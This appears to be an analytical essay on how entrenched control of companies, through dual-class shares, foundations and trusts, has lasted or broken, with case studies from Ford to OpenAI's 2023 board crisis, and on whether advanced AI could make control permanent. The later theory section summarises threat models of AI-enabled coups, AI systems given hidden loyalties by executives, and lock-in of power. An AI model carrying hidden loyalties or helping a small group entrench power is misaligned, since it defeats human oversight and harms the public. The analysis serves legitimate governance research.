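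These results count against the idea that extra votes simply keep bad chief executives in office. They are weaker evidence about lock-in, because a founder can leave the job and keep the votes, as Page and Brin did at Alphabet. Ten years is also a short time for studying lock-in. In Adams and Ferreira's data, only 21 founders, including Zuckerberg, were still running their dual-class companies 11 or more years after listing. Among companies that listed by 2015, founders had lasted an average of 8.3 years at dual-class companies and 6.1 at others, counting those still in office. Adams and Ferreira regard that cutoff as arbitrary, but the difference leaves open the possibility that a few founders become very hard to remove.

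A better study would track who holds the votes, from founder to heirs or trustees, for as long as the company exists. Anderson and colleagues come closest to this. They found that a founding family held the high-vote shares at 89% of the dual-class companies in their sample. Family control is therefore normal among established dual-class companies, but the figure combines living founders with descendants, so it doesn't show how often control survives an inheritance.

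### Companies that foundations own

Denmark has the best data on foundation ownership because foundations control many of its large companies and the state keeps detailed records. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often than other Danish firms, borrowed less and survived longer.

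Advocates of foundation ownership often quote an estimate, which they credit to Thomsen and his co-authors, that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, against about 10% of others. Selection probably explains much of this gap. Founders usually create a foundation after the business has succeeded, and a company that is 30 years old when a foundation takes ownership has already survived the years when most new firms fail. Unless researchers correct for this, they will attribute those earlier years of survival to the foundation.

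Selection is less likely to explain the stable ownership, since a foundation has no heirs who might want to sell. That applies to OpenAI's Foundation too, but the Danish companies can ignore impatient investors because they have low debt and need little outside money, while OpenAI depends on raising vast sums from investors. A foundation may therefore give an AI developer less protection from financial pressure than it gives the Danish companies. Low turnover among managers could mean that the owners are patient, or that they are slow to notice when a manager should be replaced.

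Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, compared companies listed in Copenhagen and found that those controlled by foundations rather than profit-seeking owners performed no worse than the others. Few Danish companies are both listed and foundation-owned, so the comparison could miss moderate differences. It may also favor foundations, because a foundation that kept a listed company had reason to think the company was doing well.

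*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) compares 113 foundation-owned companies in Denmark from 2003 to 2008. Companies performed better when their leadership was more separate from the foundation's, for instance when different people ran the two. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a separate foundation board judges the company more objectively, though the link may also arise because successful companies can afford a separate board.

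OpenAI's overlapping boards are the opposite arrangement. The Danish study measured profit and not safety, but the reasoning seems to apply to both.

### Harm to people outside the company

Nearly all of this research is about owners and managers. Shill (2023), in *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock*, argues that scholars have treated unequal voting rights as a conflict between managers and shareholders and overlooked the costs to everyone else. Shill worries especially about political power. American companies have constitutional rights, including to political speech, and a founder with a majority of the votes can use a huge company's resources for personal causes as well as business ones.

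Shill identifies a gap in the research but doesn't estimate how large these harms are. Technology companies with unequal votes have faced complaints about privacy, misinformation and monopoly, but so have companies with one vote per share, such as Microsoft, which has fought major antitrust cases. To show that founder control makes such harm worse, researchers would need to compare similar companies that differ mainly in who holds the votes.

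The same gap weakens the case for protecting founders from investors, because none of the studies above measured how often protected leaders turn down profitable but dangerous projects. Some research suggests that protected managers are more open with investors. Dayani (2026), for example, found that dual-class companies volunteered more earnings forecasts, particularly when the news was bad. But this openness may not extend to safety, where disclosure could attract regulators or help a competitor.

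None of these samples includes a company with a technology like frontier AI, and adding the few existing developers wouldn't help much. Statistical studies are good at detecting small differences that appear in many companies, but the main fear about AI is a rare disaster. Suppose that one dual-class company in 500 caused a catastrophe and that companies with one vote per share never did. Cremers and colleagues matched 563 dual-class companies, and a study of that size would have about a one-in-three chance of finding no catastrophe.

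## Past cases: how entrenched control held or broke

Legally entrenched control has lasted more than a century at some companies and less than a week at another. Famous cases are a poor sample, though, because journalists pay much less attention when a founder agrees to an ordinary sale. These cases can show what kinds of pressure break control, but not how often it breaks.

### Control that lasted a century

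Henry Ford bought out Ford Motor Company's outside shareholders in 1919. For the next 37 years, according to San Diego State University's *Stock Splits and Spinoffs*, his family and two charities it had founded owned all the stock. The family founded the larger charity, the Ford Foundation, in 1936, soon after Congress sharply raised the estate tax, and gave it only nonvoting stock. By the mid-1950s the foundation held 88% of the company's stock, as Time's *The Ford Family Sells* reported, while the family had every vote through a class of shares that made up about 5%.

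The Ford Foundation's trustees wanted to sell shares in Ford Motor Company and thought the buyers should get votes. The Ford family agreed to give other shareholders 60% of the votes, but its own Class B shares kept 40%, however many ordinary shares the company later issued. In return, the family received an extra 1.74% of the equity, worth nearly $60 million, according to Financial History (2017). The 1956 offering, at $657 million, was the largest sale of common stock in the United States up to then, according to Goldman Sachs' *The Power of Relationships Fuels Historic Ford Motor Company IPO*.

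The family must keep enough Class B shares to hold its 40% of the votes. Under the original terms, as Time described them, its share of the votes would fall to 30% if fewer than 2.7 million Class B shares remained, and each share would carry only one vote if fewer than 1.5 million remained. Stock splits have since raised the first threshold to about 60.75 million. The family has about 71 million Class B shares, less than 2% of the company, so it could sell roughly a seventh of them and still keep its 40%. Relatives have put most of these shares in a trust that votes them as a block.

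The hardest test came in 2006, when Ford was losing billions of dollars. William Clay Ford Jr., the founder's great-grandson, handed the chief executive's job to an outsider, Alan Mulally, and the company borrowed more than $23 billion against nearly everything it owned. Ford avoided bankruptcy in 2009, unlike General Motors and Chrysler. St. Louis Trust argues that the restructuring probably needed one group with concentrated votes. That is plausible, but the firm sells trust services to rich families, and we can't tell from one rescue what other shareholders would have done.

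Some shareholders still want to end the arrangement. A proposal reproduced in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at FORD MOTOR COMPANY* objects to family shares carrying 36 votes each. Ford's *Notice of 2026 Virtual Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that the board opposed equal votes again in 2026 and lists three Fords among its 15 nominees for director.

The family kept its influence over the company through inherited votes but lost it over the Ford Foundation, where the board chooses its own members and the family had no votes to inherit. The foundation sold its last Ford shares in 1974. Two years later Henry Ford II, a grandson of the company's founder, resigned as a trustee, complaining that the foundation's work showed little appreciation of the capitalism that had funded it.

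Ernst Abbe, a physicist and co-owner of the German optics company Carl Zeiss, wanted to spare it the fate of a famous Munich workshop that collapsed after its late manager's estate was split up, according to ABDO's *Zeiss Company History* (2019). He created a foundation, the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, in 1889, and in 1891 transferred to it his own shares and those of Zeiss's son. In 1896 he gave it a detailed statute that also served as the company's constitution, according to the foundation's own timeline. The statute gave workers rights that became standard in German law only decades later, according to Cambridge Network's *125 years of the Carl Zeiss Foundation*.

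In 1945 the American army moved more than 100 managers and scientists west from Zeiss and its sister company, the glassmaker Schott. After the war the Carl Zeiss Foundation lost all its industrial property in the Soviet zone, but the managers and scientists rebuilt both businesses in the west, and the foundation took a new legal seat in West Germany. An East German company also claimed the Zeiss name, and the two sides fought over it in courts around the world until they settled in 1971. The businesses reunited after the Berlin Wall fell.

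Today the foundation is the sole shareholder of both companies and still funds science, as Abbe intended. The companies were legally part of the foundation until 2004, when a reform made them separate corporations and modernized the statute, according to Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung's *Structure*. The foundation says the reform left Abbe's principles intact, but it has an interest in saying so. His rule about who owns the shares has needed little interpretation, even as the business moved from microscopes to the optics in machines that print AI chips.

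Elected governments also provide a continuing outside check on Zeiss that frontier AI developers lack, because the science ministers of two German states administer its foundation.

### Families that fell out

Rupert Murdoch's family controls the media companies Fox and News Corp with well under half the votes in each. In 1999, after his second divorce, Murdoch put the family's shares in an irrevocable trust. He would control it for life, and then his four eldest children would have equal votes. Three of them could therefore outvote the fourth, Lachlan, who runs Fox and shares his father's politics.

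In 2023 Murdoch tried to amend the trust so that Lachlan alone would decide. He argued that this would benefit all the children financially, presumably because Fox News was worth more if it stayed conservative. Edmund Gorman, a probate commissioner in Nevada, rejected the plan in December 2024. In a sealed opinion, which The New York Times obtained and Fortune (2024) quoted, he called the plan a "carefully crafted charade" and found that father and son had acted in bad faith.

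The family settled in September 2025, when the three other siblings gave up their stakes for about $1.1 billion each and Lachlan became the sole decision-maker, according to Bloomberg Law's *Murdoch’s $3.3 Billion Succession Deal Hands Lachlan Control* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that his side's holding company would have about 36% of Fox's voting shares and 33% of News Corp's.

Murdoch designed the 1999 trust to share power after his death, but his family replaced it while he was still alive. Gorman had protected the trust from Murdoch himself, but he had no reason to block a deal that all the siblings accepted.

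Sumner Redstone controlled two media companies, Viacom and CBS, through a family cinema chain called National Amusements. The chain held about 80% of the votes in each company but only roughly a tenth of the equity. Redstone's trust held 80% of National Amusements, and seven trustees would vote that stake when he died or became incapacitated.

By 2015 Redstone was 92 and could barely speak. A former companion asked a Los Angeles court to find that he had lacked the mental capacity to remove her as his health-care agent. The judge dismissed her case in May 2016 after seeing recorded testimony in which Redstone made clear he wanted her gone. Less than two weeks later, Redstone removed Viacom's chief executive, Philippe Dauman, from the group of future trustees. Dauman sued, claiming that Redstone no longer understood his own decisions and that his daughter Shari was manipulating him.

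The two sides settled that August and Dauman left Viacom, so no court decided whether Redstone had been competent to make the change. For months, outsiders couldn't tell who controlled the company. The same problem could arise at any AI developer whose founder's votes pass to someone else if the founder becomes incapacitated. Someone has to decide when that has happened, and the people closest to the founder may benefit from denying it.

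In 2018 the CBS board tried to end the Redstone family's control by issuing new voting shares to all shareholders, which would have cut the family's holding company, National Amusements, to about 20% of the votes. The Delaware Court of Chancery refused to stop the family from using its existing votes to resist. CBS dropped the plan in a settlement that September, as its chief executive, Leslie Moonves, left over allegations of sexual misconduct.

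Shari Redstone merged the two companies in 2019, and her father died the next year. The combined company, later renamed Paramount, struggled with debt and the decline of cable television. In August 2025 the family sold National Amusements to a group led by David Ellison, the son of Oracle's co-founder, in a deal worth $2.4 billion. The family had kept control through repeated lawsuits, but sold because the business was weakening.

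### An attorney general blocks a sale

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, had no children. He set up a trust in 1909 for a school for orphans and later gave it his shares in the company. By 2002 the trust had about 77% of the company's votes and roughly a third of its equity. More than half of the trust's money was in company stock, so its trustees decided to diversify by selling the company. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion.

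Residents and workers in Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for their jobs. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was then running for governor, went to court to stop the sale, arguing that it would harm the community. A judge granted a temporary injunction in September, and the trustees soon rejected Wrigley's offer by ten votes to seven. Pennsylvania then passed a law that gave attorneys general more power to challenge such a sale. Most of the trustees left their posts within months. A 2016 offer of about $23 billion for Hershey from the food company Mondelez also failed.

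Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated that blocking the 2002 sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth. Roughly $850 million of that belonged to the trust, so by this estimate the official responsible for protecting the children cost them a great deal of money. The estimate is based on share prices over a few days and leaves out what a closed factory might have cost the town. Hershey shares are worth far more now than in 2002, but so are many other shares the trust could have bought.

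In this case, public supervision made entrenched control last longer. Elected officials have reasons to defend local jobs that may have little to do with a charity's purpose. California's agreement with OpenAI, for example, protects the location of its headquarters as well as its mission. An attorney general might therefore resist a sale that moved an AI company elsewhere, even if the buyer was more careful about safety.

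### Two boards that used their power

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns 28% of the shares in the drug maker Novo Nordisk but has about 77% of the votes. In 2025 the company's shares slumped as it fell behind its rival Eli Lilly in obesity drugs, and it replaced its chief executive. The foundation also wanted a largely new board. The existing directors proposed adding some new skills to the board while keeping continuity, and Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on October 21 that the two sides had failed to agree.

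The directors gave way without a long fight. Novo Nordisk reported that on November 14 its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors stepped down, and shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair. Sørensen had run the company for 16 years and also chaired the foundation. An observer quoted in Fortune (2025) could not recall such a large shake-up in almost 20 years.

The episode shows that a foundation can act quickly when it holds enough votes. It also reduced the separation between the foundation and the company, which Hansmann and Thomsen had associated with better performance in Denmark. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the foundation needs the company's profits to pay for its medical research and other causes. Its goals therefore largely matched those of the investors, even if they disagreed about how to achieve them.

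In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had legal control of the whole business, and the company had warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". At noon on November 17, the directors told Sam Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, was not on the call and resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

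The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it, but gave few details. Over the weekend, investors and senior managers pressed the directors to take him back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them they couldn't have a duty to let the company die. According to Fried and Reiter, one director answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

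On November 19 the board appointed its second interim chief executive in three days, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, who had taken part in the dismissal. Many employees had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Late on November 21 the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Adam D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat.

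People still disagree about why the board acted. Fried and Reiter think safety concerns were probably part of the reason, whereas Stokel-Walker cites an independent review that blamed a breakdown in trust. In 2026, former directors testified in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them (Fortune, 2026). Whatever its motive, the board had little power over employees who could all move to the same new employer.

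If the directors had refused to yield, they would have kept OpenAI's name, its models and complete legal control. But Microsoft already had a licence to much of the technology, so the former staff could have continued their work there. Zeiss's experts had done something similar after the war, when they rebuilt the company in the west without its factories.

OpenAI's directors might have done better with more preparation. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had an experienced successor ready, gave shareholders more than three weeks' notice and left the new chief executive in place. OpenAI's board surprised its largest investor and never persuaded its staff that it had good reasons. But even with more preparation, employees would still have expected to lose a lot of money if the board won.

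### Guardians against an owner

Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, gave self-appointed directors power over a mission long before Anthropic or OpenAI did. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, their agreements created an 11-seat board. Unilever filled two seats, appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. The other nine directors elected one another, and only they could remove one of their own. They had the main responsibility for the company's social mission and brand integrity.

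The two sides kept their disagreements private for two decades, and the independent directors had some successes. For example, they say they stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank by not renewing the licence of Avi Zinger, its Israeli manufacturer. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so Zinger apparently couldn't stop selling in the West Bank while still selling in Israel. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel, against the directors' wishes.

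At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by permanently transferring the Israeli business to him, along with the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. The independent directors had wanted to end sales in the West Bank, but after the transfer they had no power to do so. They sued Unilever that July, settled in December and sued again in 2024.

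Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum's new rules for Ben & Jerry's board included a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026, six of the eight board members had left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

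A federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed most of the directors' lawsuit in August 2026. He held that the plain meaning of the merger agreement gave them no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). They can still challenge the new eligibility rules. Days after the ruling, the company named three new independent directors. Ben Cohen, a co-founder, told Wells-Spackman (*Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch*, 2026) that the company had added them improperly. A company spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement.

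Ben & Jerry's directors had a written right to choose their successors, but the ruling shows they had only a limited right to go to court when the owner changed the rules. Anthropic hasn't published the agreement that governs its trust, so outsiders can't check whether its trustees could enforce their powers or would have to depend on the company to respect them.

Fried and Reiter use the case to add to the usual worry about AI companies, which is that guardians of a mission will do too little to resist investors. They think guardians may also do too much, because they answer to nobody and lose nothing if they are wrong. Guardians could then hurt investors and defeat their own mission at once. Besides Ben & Jerry's, they cite OpenAI, where Altman stayed while most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Sutskever and other researchers known for their concern about safety later left to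 start rival companies.

They know of only two companies with investors, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, that have had mission guardians whom investors couldn't remove, and both went through a public crisis. They think Anthropic's provision for removing its trust lowers this risk but also makes the trust less able to protect the public. They doubt that OpenAI will have another such crisis soon, partly because the new directors were presumably chosen to behave differently. They are more worried about the long run, because nobody can know who will sit on OpenAI's board in 20 years. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, nobody expected the ice cream company's directors to end up fighting Unilever over Israel.

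Two companies are very weak evidence for a general rule, especially since one of them had 20 fairly quiet years first. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the 2021 announcement, but it also published disappointing results that month, and rising commodity prices had hurt its profit margins. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the owners are to blame instead, because they removed directors, withheld money from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation and silenced the brand on issues it was supposed to address. Magnum says it is committed to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

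Both boards also failed partly because they had too little practical power. Ben & Jerry's directors couldn't control the chief executive or the company's assets, and OpenAI's directors couldn't keep their staff. Guardians with these powers might protect a mission much better, but they would also be harder to stop if they were wrong.

### Who gained control when it broke

When entrenched control broke in these cases, another small group usually took over. Lachlan Murdoch won the power that four siblings were supposed to share, the Ellisons replaced the Redstones, and Magnum gained influence over Ben & Jerry's mission. OpenAI's new directors fill vacancies themselves, as the old ones did. Ford is the main exception. Ordinary shareholders gained most of the votes there because a charity wanted to sell its stock.

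The Murdoch and Redstone heirs fought over control of their family companies. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation have no heirs, but both companies still depend on outside money and on staff who can leave.

Courts mostly decided what old documents meant and who could enforce them, and rarely took control away from anyone. The Delaware court ruled on CBS's request for a temporary order within days, but the Murdoch and Ben & Jerry's rulings took about a year or longer. OpenAI's employees and investors reversed the board's decision in less than five days. A dispute over whether to release a model could likewise end before a judge had fully heard the case.

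## Theory: whether advanced AI would make legal control last longer

Entrenched control of companies has often ended because the people involved died, quarrelled, left or changed their minds. Some theorists argue that advanced AI could remove most of these causes. If they are right, someone could control an AI developer for longer than people have controlled companies through family trusts and dual-class shares.

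### How AI could preserve an institution's aims

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that if AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, an institution could pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years. The paper counts something as locked in once its range of possible outcomes has become much narrower, even if someone still has the power to change it.

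Finnveden and colleagues' first premise is that computers could store aims without losing any detail. Software can correct damaged data by keeping several copies and accepting the majority version. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time and a majority of five about 0.001%. But a perfect copy of a document doesn't settle what it means. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest storing a mind that later generations could question, such as an AI that had discussed many hard cases with the founders.

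The next premise is that AI could carry out those aims faithfully. Human staff also want money, status and safety. Developers might train an AI to care only about the institution's goal and test it in thousands of simulated crises. The AI's values might still shift as it learned about the world. To guard against this, the institution could restart the original version for every important decision, brief several copies in different ways and compare their answers. If an argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could withhold it from them.

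The last premise is that nobody could stop such an institution. If it already had uncontested military and economic power, it could run enough loyal AIs to watch every possible challenger. It could also keep copies around the world of everything it needed, so no local disaster would destroy it.

Finnveden and colleagues address what is possible, not what is likely. They are fairly confident about storage and about protection from outsiders, and less sure that an AI's goals would stay fixed. They also assume that researchers will learn how to give AI the goals they intend, and they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge if that doesn't happen.

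The last premise supposes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and let it defend itself. No company charter or trust comes close to meeting that condition. Only the first two premises apply to an ordinary founder. AI might help trustees keep to a founder's purpose, but it wouldn't protect them from a court or a legislature.

### How temporary control could become permanent

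In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill explains how a group might get from limited control to that kind of dominance. Leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and says the dominant power could be a country or a company.

The argument works only if each period in power makes the next one safer for the leaders. Suppose they have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period. If the risk stays at 10%, they have about a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, and they will almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk halves each period, they have about an 81% chance of never losing it. So far, corporate control has not become steadily more secure in this way. Murdoch, Redstone and OpenAI's first board all faced their most serious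 challenges after years in power.

High-vote shares or a self-electing board could keep the same people in control of a company for the first ten years. They would then need a way to turn the company's products into power over other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how that could happen. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI could do the work of both. The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the strongest models.

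A company's controller is well placed for all three, since whoever picks the executives indirectly picks who trains the models. An executive might, for example, give a model a hidden loyalty that persisted after a government bought the model. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities more widely. These measures would limit what a controller could do, even if the same person kept the votes.

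### What AI would do to the old causes of change

Of the causes that end legal control, AI might remove death most completely. MacAskill expects that AI could lead to medicine that stops ageing, or to digital copies of people. Either would undermine legal limits that depend on a human life. Alphabet's founders would keep their extra votes indefinitely if they never died. The strict rule against perpetuities, which New York still has, would stop working if the measuring lives had no end. A sunset on a fixed date would still take effect. If a founder died but left a digital copy, a court would presumably treat the founder as dead and the copy as software, unless the law had changed.

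However, longer lives might not prolong control by much. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing, because rivals remove most dictators before old age does. But they also cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. Founders with a secure majority face fewer rivals than dictators do, so death may do more to limit their control.

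AI would help less with quarrels among heirs. It could manage a family's shares and give every relative the same information, but the Murdoch siblings fell out because they wanted different things, and in the end they all agreed to replace the trust. If heirs have a legal right to settle their dispute, a loyal AI adviser can't stop them.

If AI can do their work, employees could lose most of the power they get from refusing to cooperate. In 2023, OpenAI's employees threatened to leave and got the board to reverse its dismissal of Sam Altman, the chief executive. That threat would have been much weaker if AI could have replaced them. Who would benefit is less clear, and would depend on whom the AI workers obeyed. If they had followed whoever the board legally appointed, the directors could have dismissed Altman and kept the company running. If they had answered to the chief executive, the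 board's legal authority would have been even weaker than it was. A company's instructions to its AI workers about whom to obey in a dispute could therefore become as important as its charter.

A loss of staff power would also remove a check on recklessness. Employees can refuse to build something dangerous, report it to a regulator or leave for a competitor. An AI workforce might do some of this if its developers wanted it to, but a controller who disliked this behavior could order a different version.

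AI seems best suited to solving the problem of trustees drifting from the founder's aims, at least if the trustees want help. But a company would still need money, chips and customers, no matter how much automation reduced its wage bill.

### Whether an AI could be a trustee or a director

Under current law, an AI can't hold any of these positions. Delaware requires every company director to be a natural person. A trustee must be able to own property and answer for it in court, and American law doesn't treat AI systems as legal persons. Delaware's statute on directed trusts gives the adviser's role to "persons", which can include companies but not software.

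A founder could come close to giving an AI control of a trust's shares by using a company as an intermediary. The trust document could name a limited liability company as the adviser that votes the shares, and the company's agreement could require its managers to follow a particular AI's recommendations. Delaware lets such an agreement remove the managers' fiduciary duties, though not the basic duty to act in good faith. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that a company like this could lose its last human member and leave software in effective control. Under many statutes, a company dissolves if it stays without members for long, so the scheme depends on careful drafting and on courts that tolerate it.

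Delaware law also lets a company's charter make a share's voting power depend on facts outside the charter, including a decision by "any person or body". A company could, for instance, give its safety trustees extra votes whenever a specified AI reported that a model had failed a safety test. The report might count as an outside fact even though the AI isn't a person, but that would be a new question for a court.

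Human directors can already ask an AI for advice, but they have to make the decision themselves. A board that always followed the AI's advice could face a claim that it had abandoned its duties. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. Because the statute describes those experts as persons, directors who relied on an AI alone would have less certain protection.

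Building a founder's instructions into an AI would be technically easy in a crude form. Someone could give a model the trust document, the founder's letters and records of past decisions, then ask it what the founder would have wanted. A court might treat the answer as evidence of the founder's wishes, much like a letter of wishes, but wouldn't have to follow it.

The answer would also depend on how someone described the situation. A trustee who wanted to release a model could emphasize the danger of falling behind a competitor, while one who opposed the release could begin with the failed safety tests. Finnveden and colleagues would brief many copies in different ways, which should expose some of this manipulation. But their method requires the testers to be about as capable as the systems they test, and a model frozen in 2026 would probably be far less capable than the systems it had to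 judge in 2040. If the trustees replaced it with a newer model, they would have to decide whether the replacement still had the founder's values.

An AI developer faces an additional conflict of interest, because the trustees' adviser might well be one of the company's own models. Executives who could retrain that model would have influence over the trustees meant to supervise them. An independent body could reduce this risk by holding the adviser's weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and running the model on separate computers.

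With those precautions, an AI adviser could make protective structures work better. Anthropic's trustees come mostly from outside AI research, and a trustworthy adviser could help them examine a safety report without relying on the company's staff. The adviser would also have no shares to sell. But it shouldn't make permanent the present opinions of the founder, who may be wrong about what safety requires. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Oregon's stewardship trusts already allow something similar, because the people a company affects can elect the trust's committee.

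### Inherited capital after automation

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel worry more about wealth than about votes. They revisit Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A hammer is of little use without a worker to swing it, so when the rich accumulated more capital, the returns on it fell and wages rose.

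Economists measure this effect with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily capital can replace labour. In a standard model, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to (*K*/*L*) raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. Suppose capital starts with a third of all income and then grows a hundredfold while the workforce stays the same. Capital's share falls to about 0.5% if σ is 0.5, but rises to 83% if σ is 2. Most estimates for the past are below 1, but Trammell and Patel argue that robots and AI will eventually push σ well above 1.

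Almost all income would then go to the owners of capital, and today's owners are a small group. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of household-held public stock, and the poorest half own 1%. New entrepreneurs now displace some old fortunes. If the entrepreneurs were machines that someone owned, that would stop, and fortunes would be lost mainly when heirs spent them.

Trammell and Patel therefore expect wealthy families to invest in "commitment technology", which includes trusts that restrict spending and perhaps AI agents that stick to a fixed policy. Foundations would gain too, because American private foundations must spend only about 5% of their assets a year, which would hardly matter if capital earned many times that. Suppose a foundation and a family each earn 30% a year, but the foundation spends 5% of its assets annually and the family spends 15%. If they start with equal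 assets, the foundation will have about 65 times as much as the family after 50 years.

This argument applies to some AI developers more than others. Musk owns nearly half of SpaceX and the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so both could accumulate enormous wealth. Anthropic's controlling shares carry no economic rights, so if its founders give away most of their ordinary shares, they will have a great deal of power over Anthropic but much less money to buy other companies.

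In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. He says this would require either that people become useless at every task or that capital grow without limit. In the second case, the return on capital must always cover depreciation plus the 3% to 5% a year that savers want for waiting. Rapid progress raises depreciation by making old equipment obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, so they would have to earn about a third of their value every year. Albrecht thinks capital's share could plausibly stop at 60% or 70%.

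Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, a follow-up to the Patel essay, replies that labour's share approaches zero in every standard model if automation goes far enough. This disagreement matters less for corporate control than for wages, because even if capital received only 70% of income, heirs who saved most of their capital income would become much more powerful than they are today.

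A more basic criticism, which Zvi Mowshowitz makes in *Dos Capital*, is that the argument assumes people remain the main owners of capital and that everyone respects their property rights however rich they become. If AI systems could own property, they would probably invest better than people and end up with most of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson also finds it odd to imagine such capable AI still obeying the property laws of 2025.

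To prevent permanent inequality, Trammell and Patel propose high taxes on capital and large inheritances, and perhaps a minimum rate of spending. Mowshowitz replies that an inheritance tax would raise little if the rich stopped dying. Taxes on capital are also hard to enforce because owners can invest elsewhere, and automated factories could go almost anywhere, including international waters and space.

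### Rivals and open-weight models

A founder can keep a permanent majority at a company even after the company stops being important. Frontier AI developers compete closely, and by December 2026 the best open-weight models, which come from China, were only months behind the strongest public models. Anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify these models without asking the developer. If the lead stays this small, a controller who refuses to release a capability mostly delays others' access to it.

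The leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so comparisons of public models may understate their lead. MacAskill thinks even a small lead could become decisive if AI greatly speeds up AI research. If the leader's AI made research ten times faster six months before anyone else's did, the leader could make five years of progress at today's pace in those six months. The follower might then get the same boost, but the leader would have had time to use its advantage.

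Whether leads will grow or shrink is therefore one of the main uncertainties in this debate. Today's close competition is good evidence that no founder has decisive power now, but weaker evidence about a period when AI does most of the research, particularly if the leader keeps its best models in-house and competitors can't learn from them.

### The government's power over a company

The legal rights created by shares and trusts last only while a state enforces them. Belgium abolished unequal shareholder voting rights in 1934, and the Carl Zeiss Foundation lost its factories in the Soviet zone after the Second World War. Governments can also leave voting rights in place but limit how a company may use them.

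Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 showed the strength and limits of this power. In January, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3, and three days later his department ordered officials to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

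Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August a federal judge in California found that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1 (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority accepted that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing authorized military tasks.

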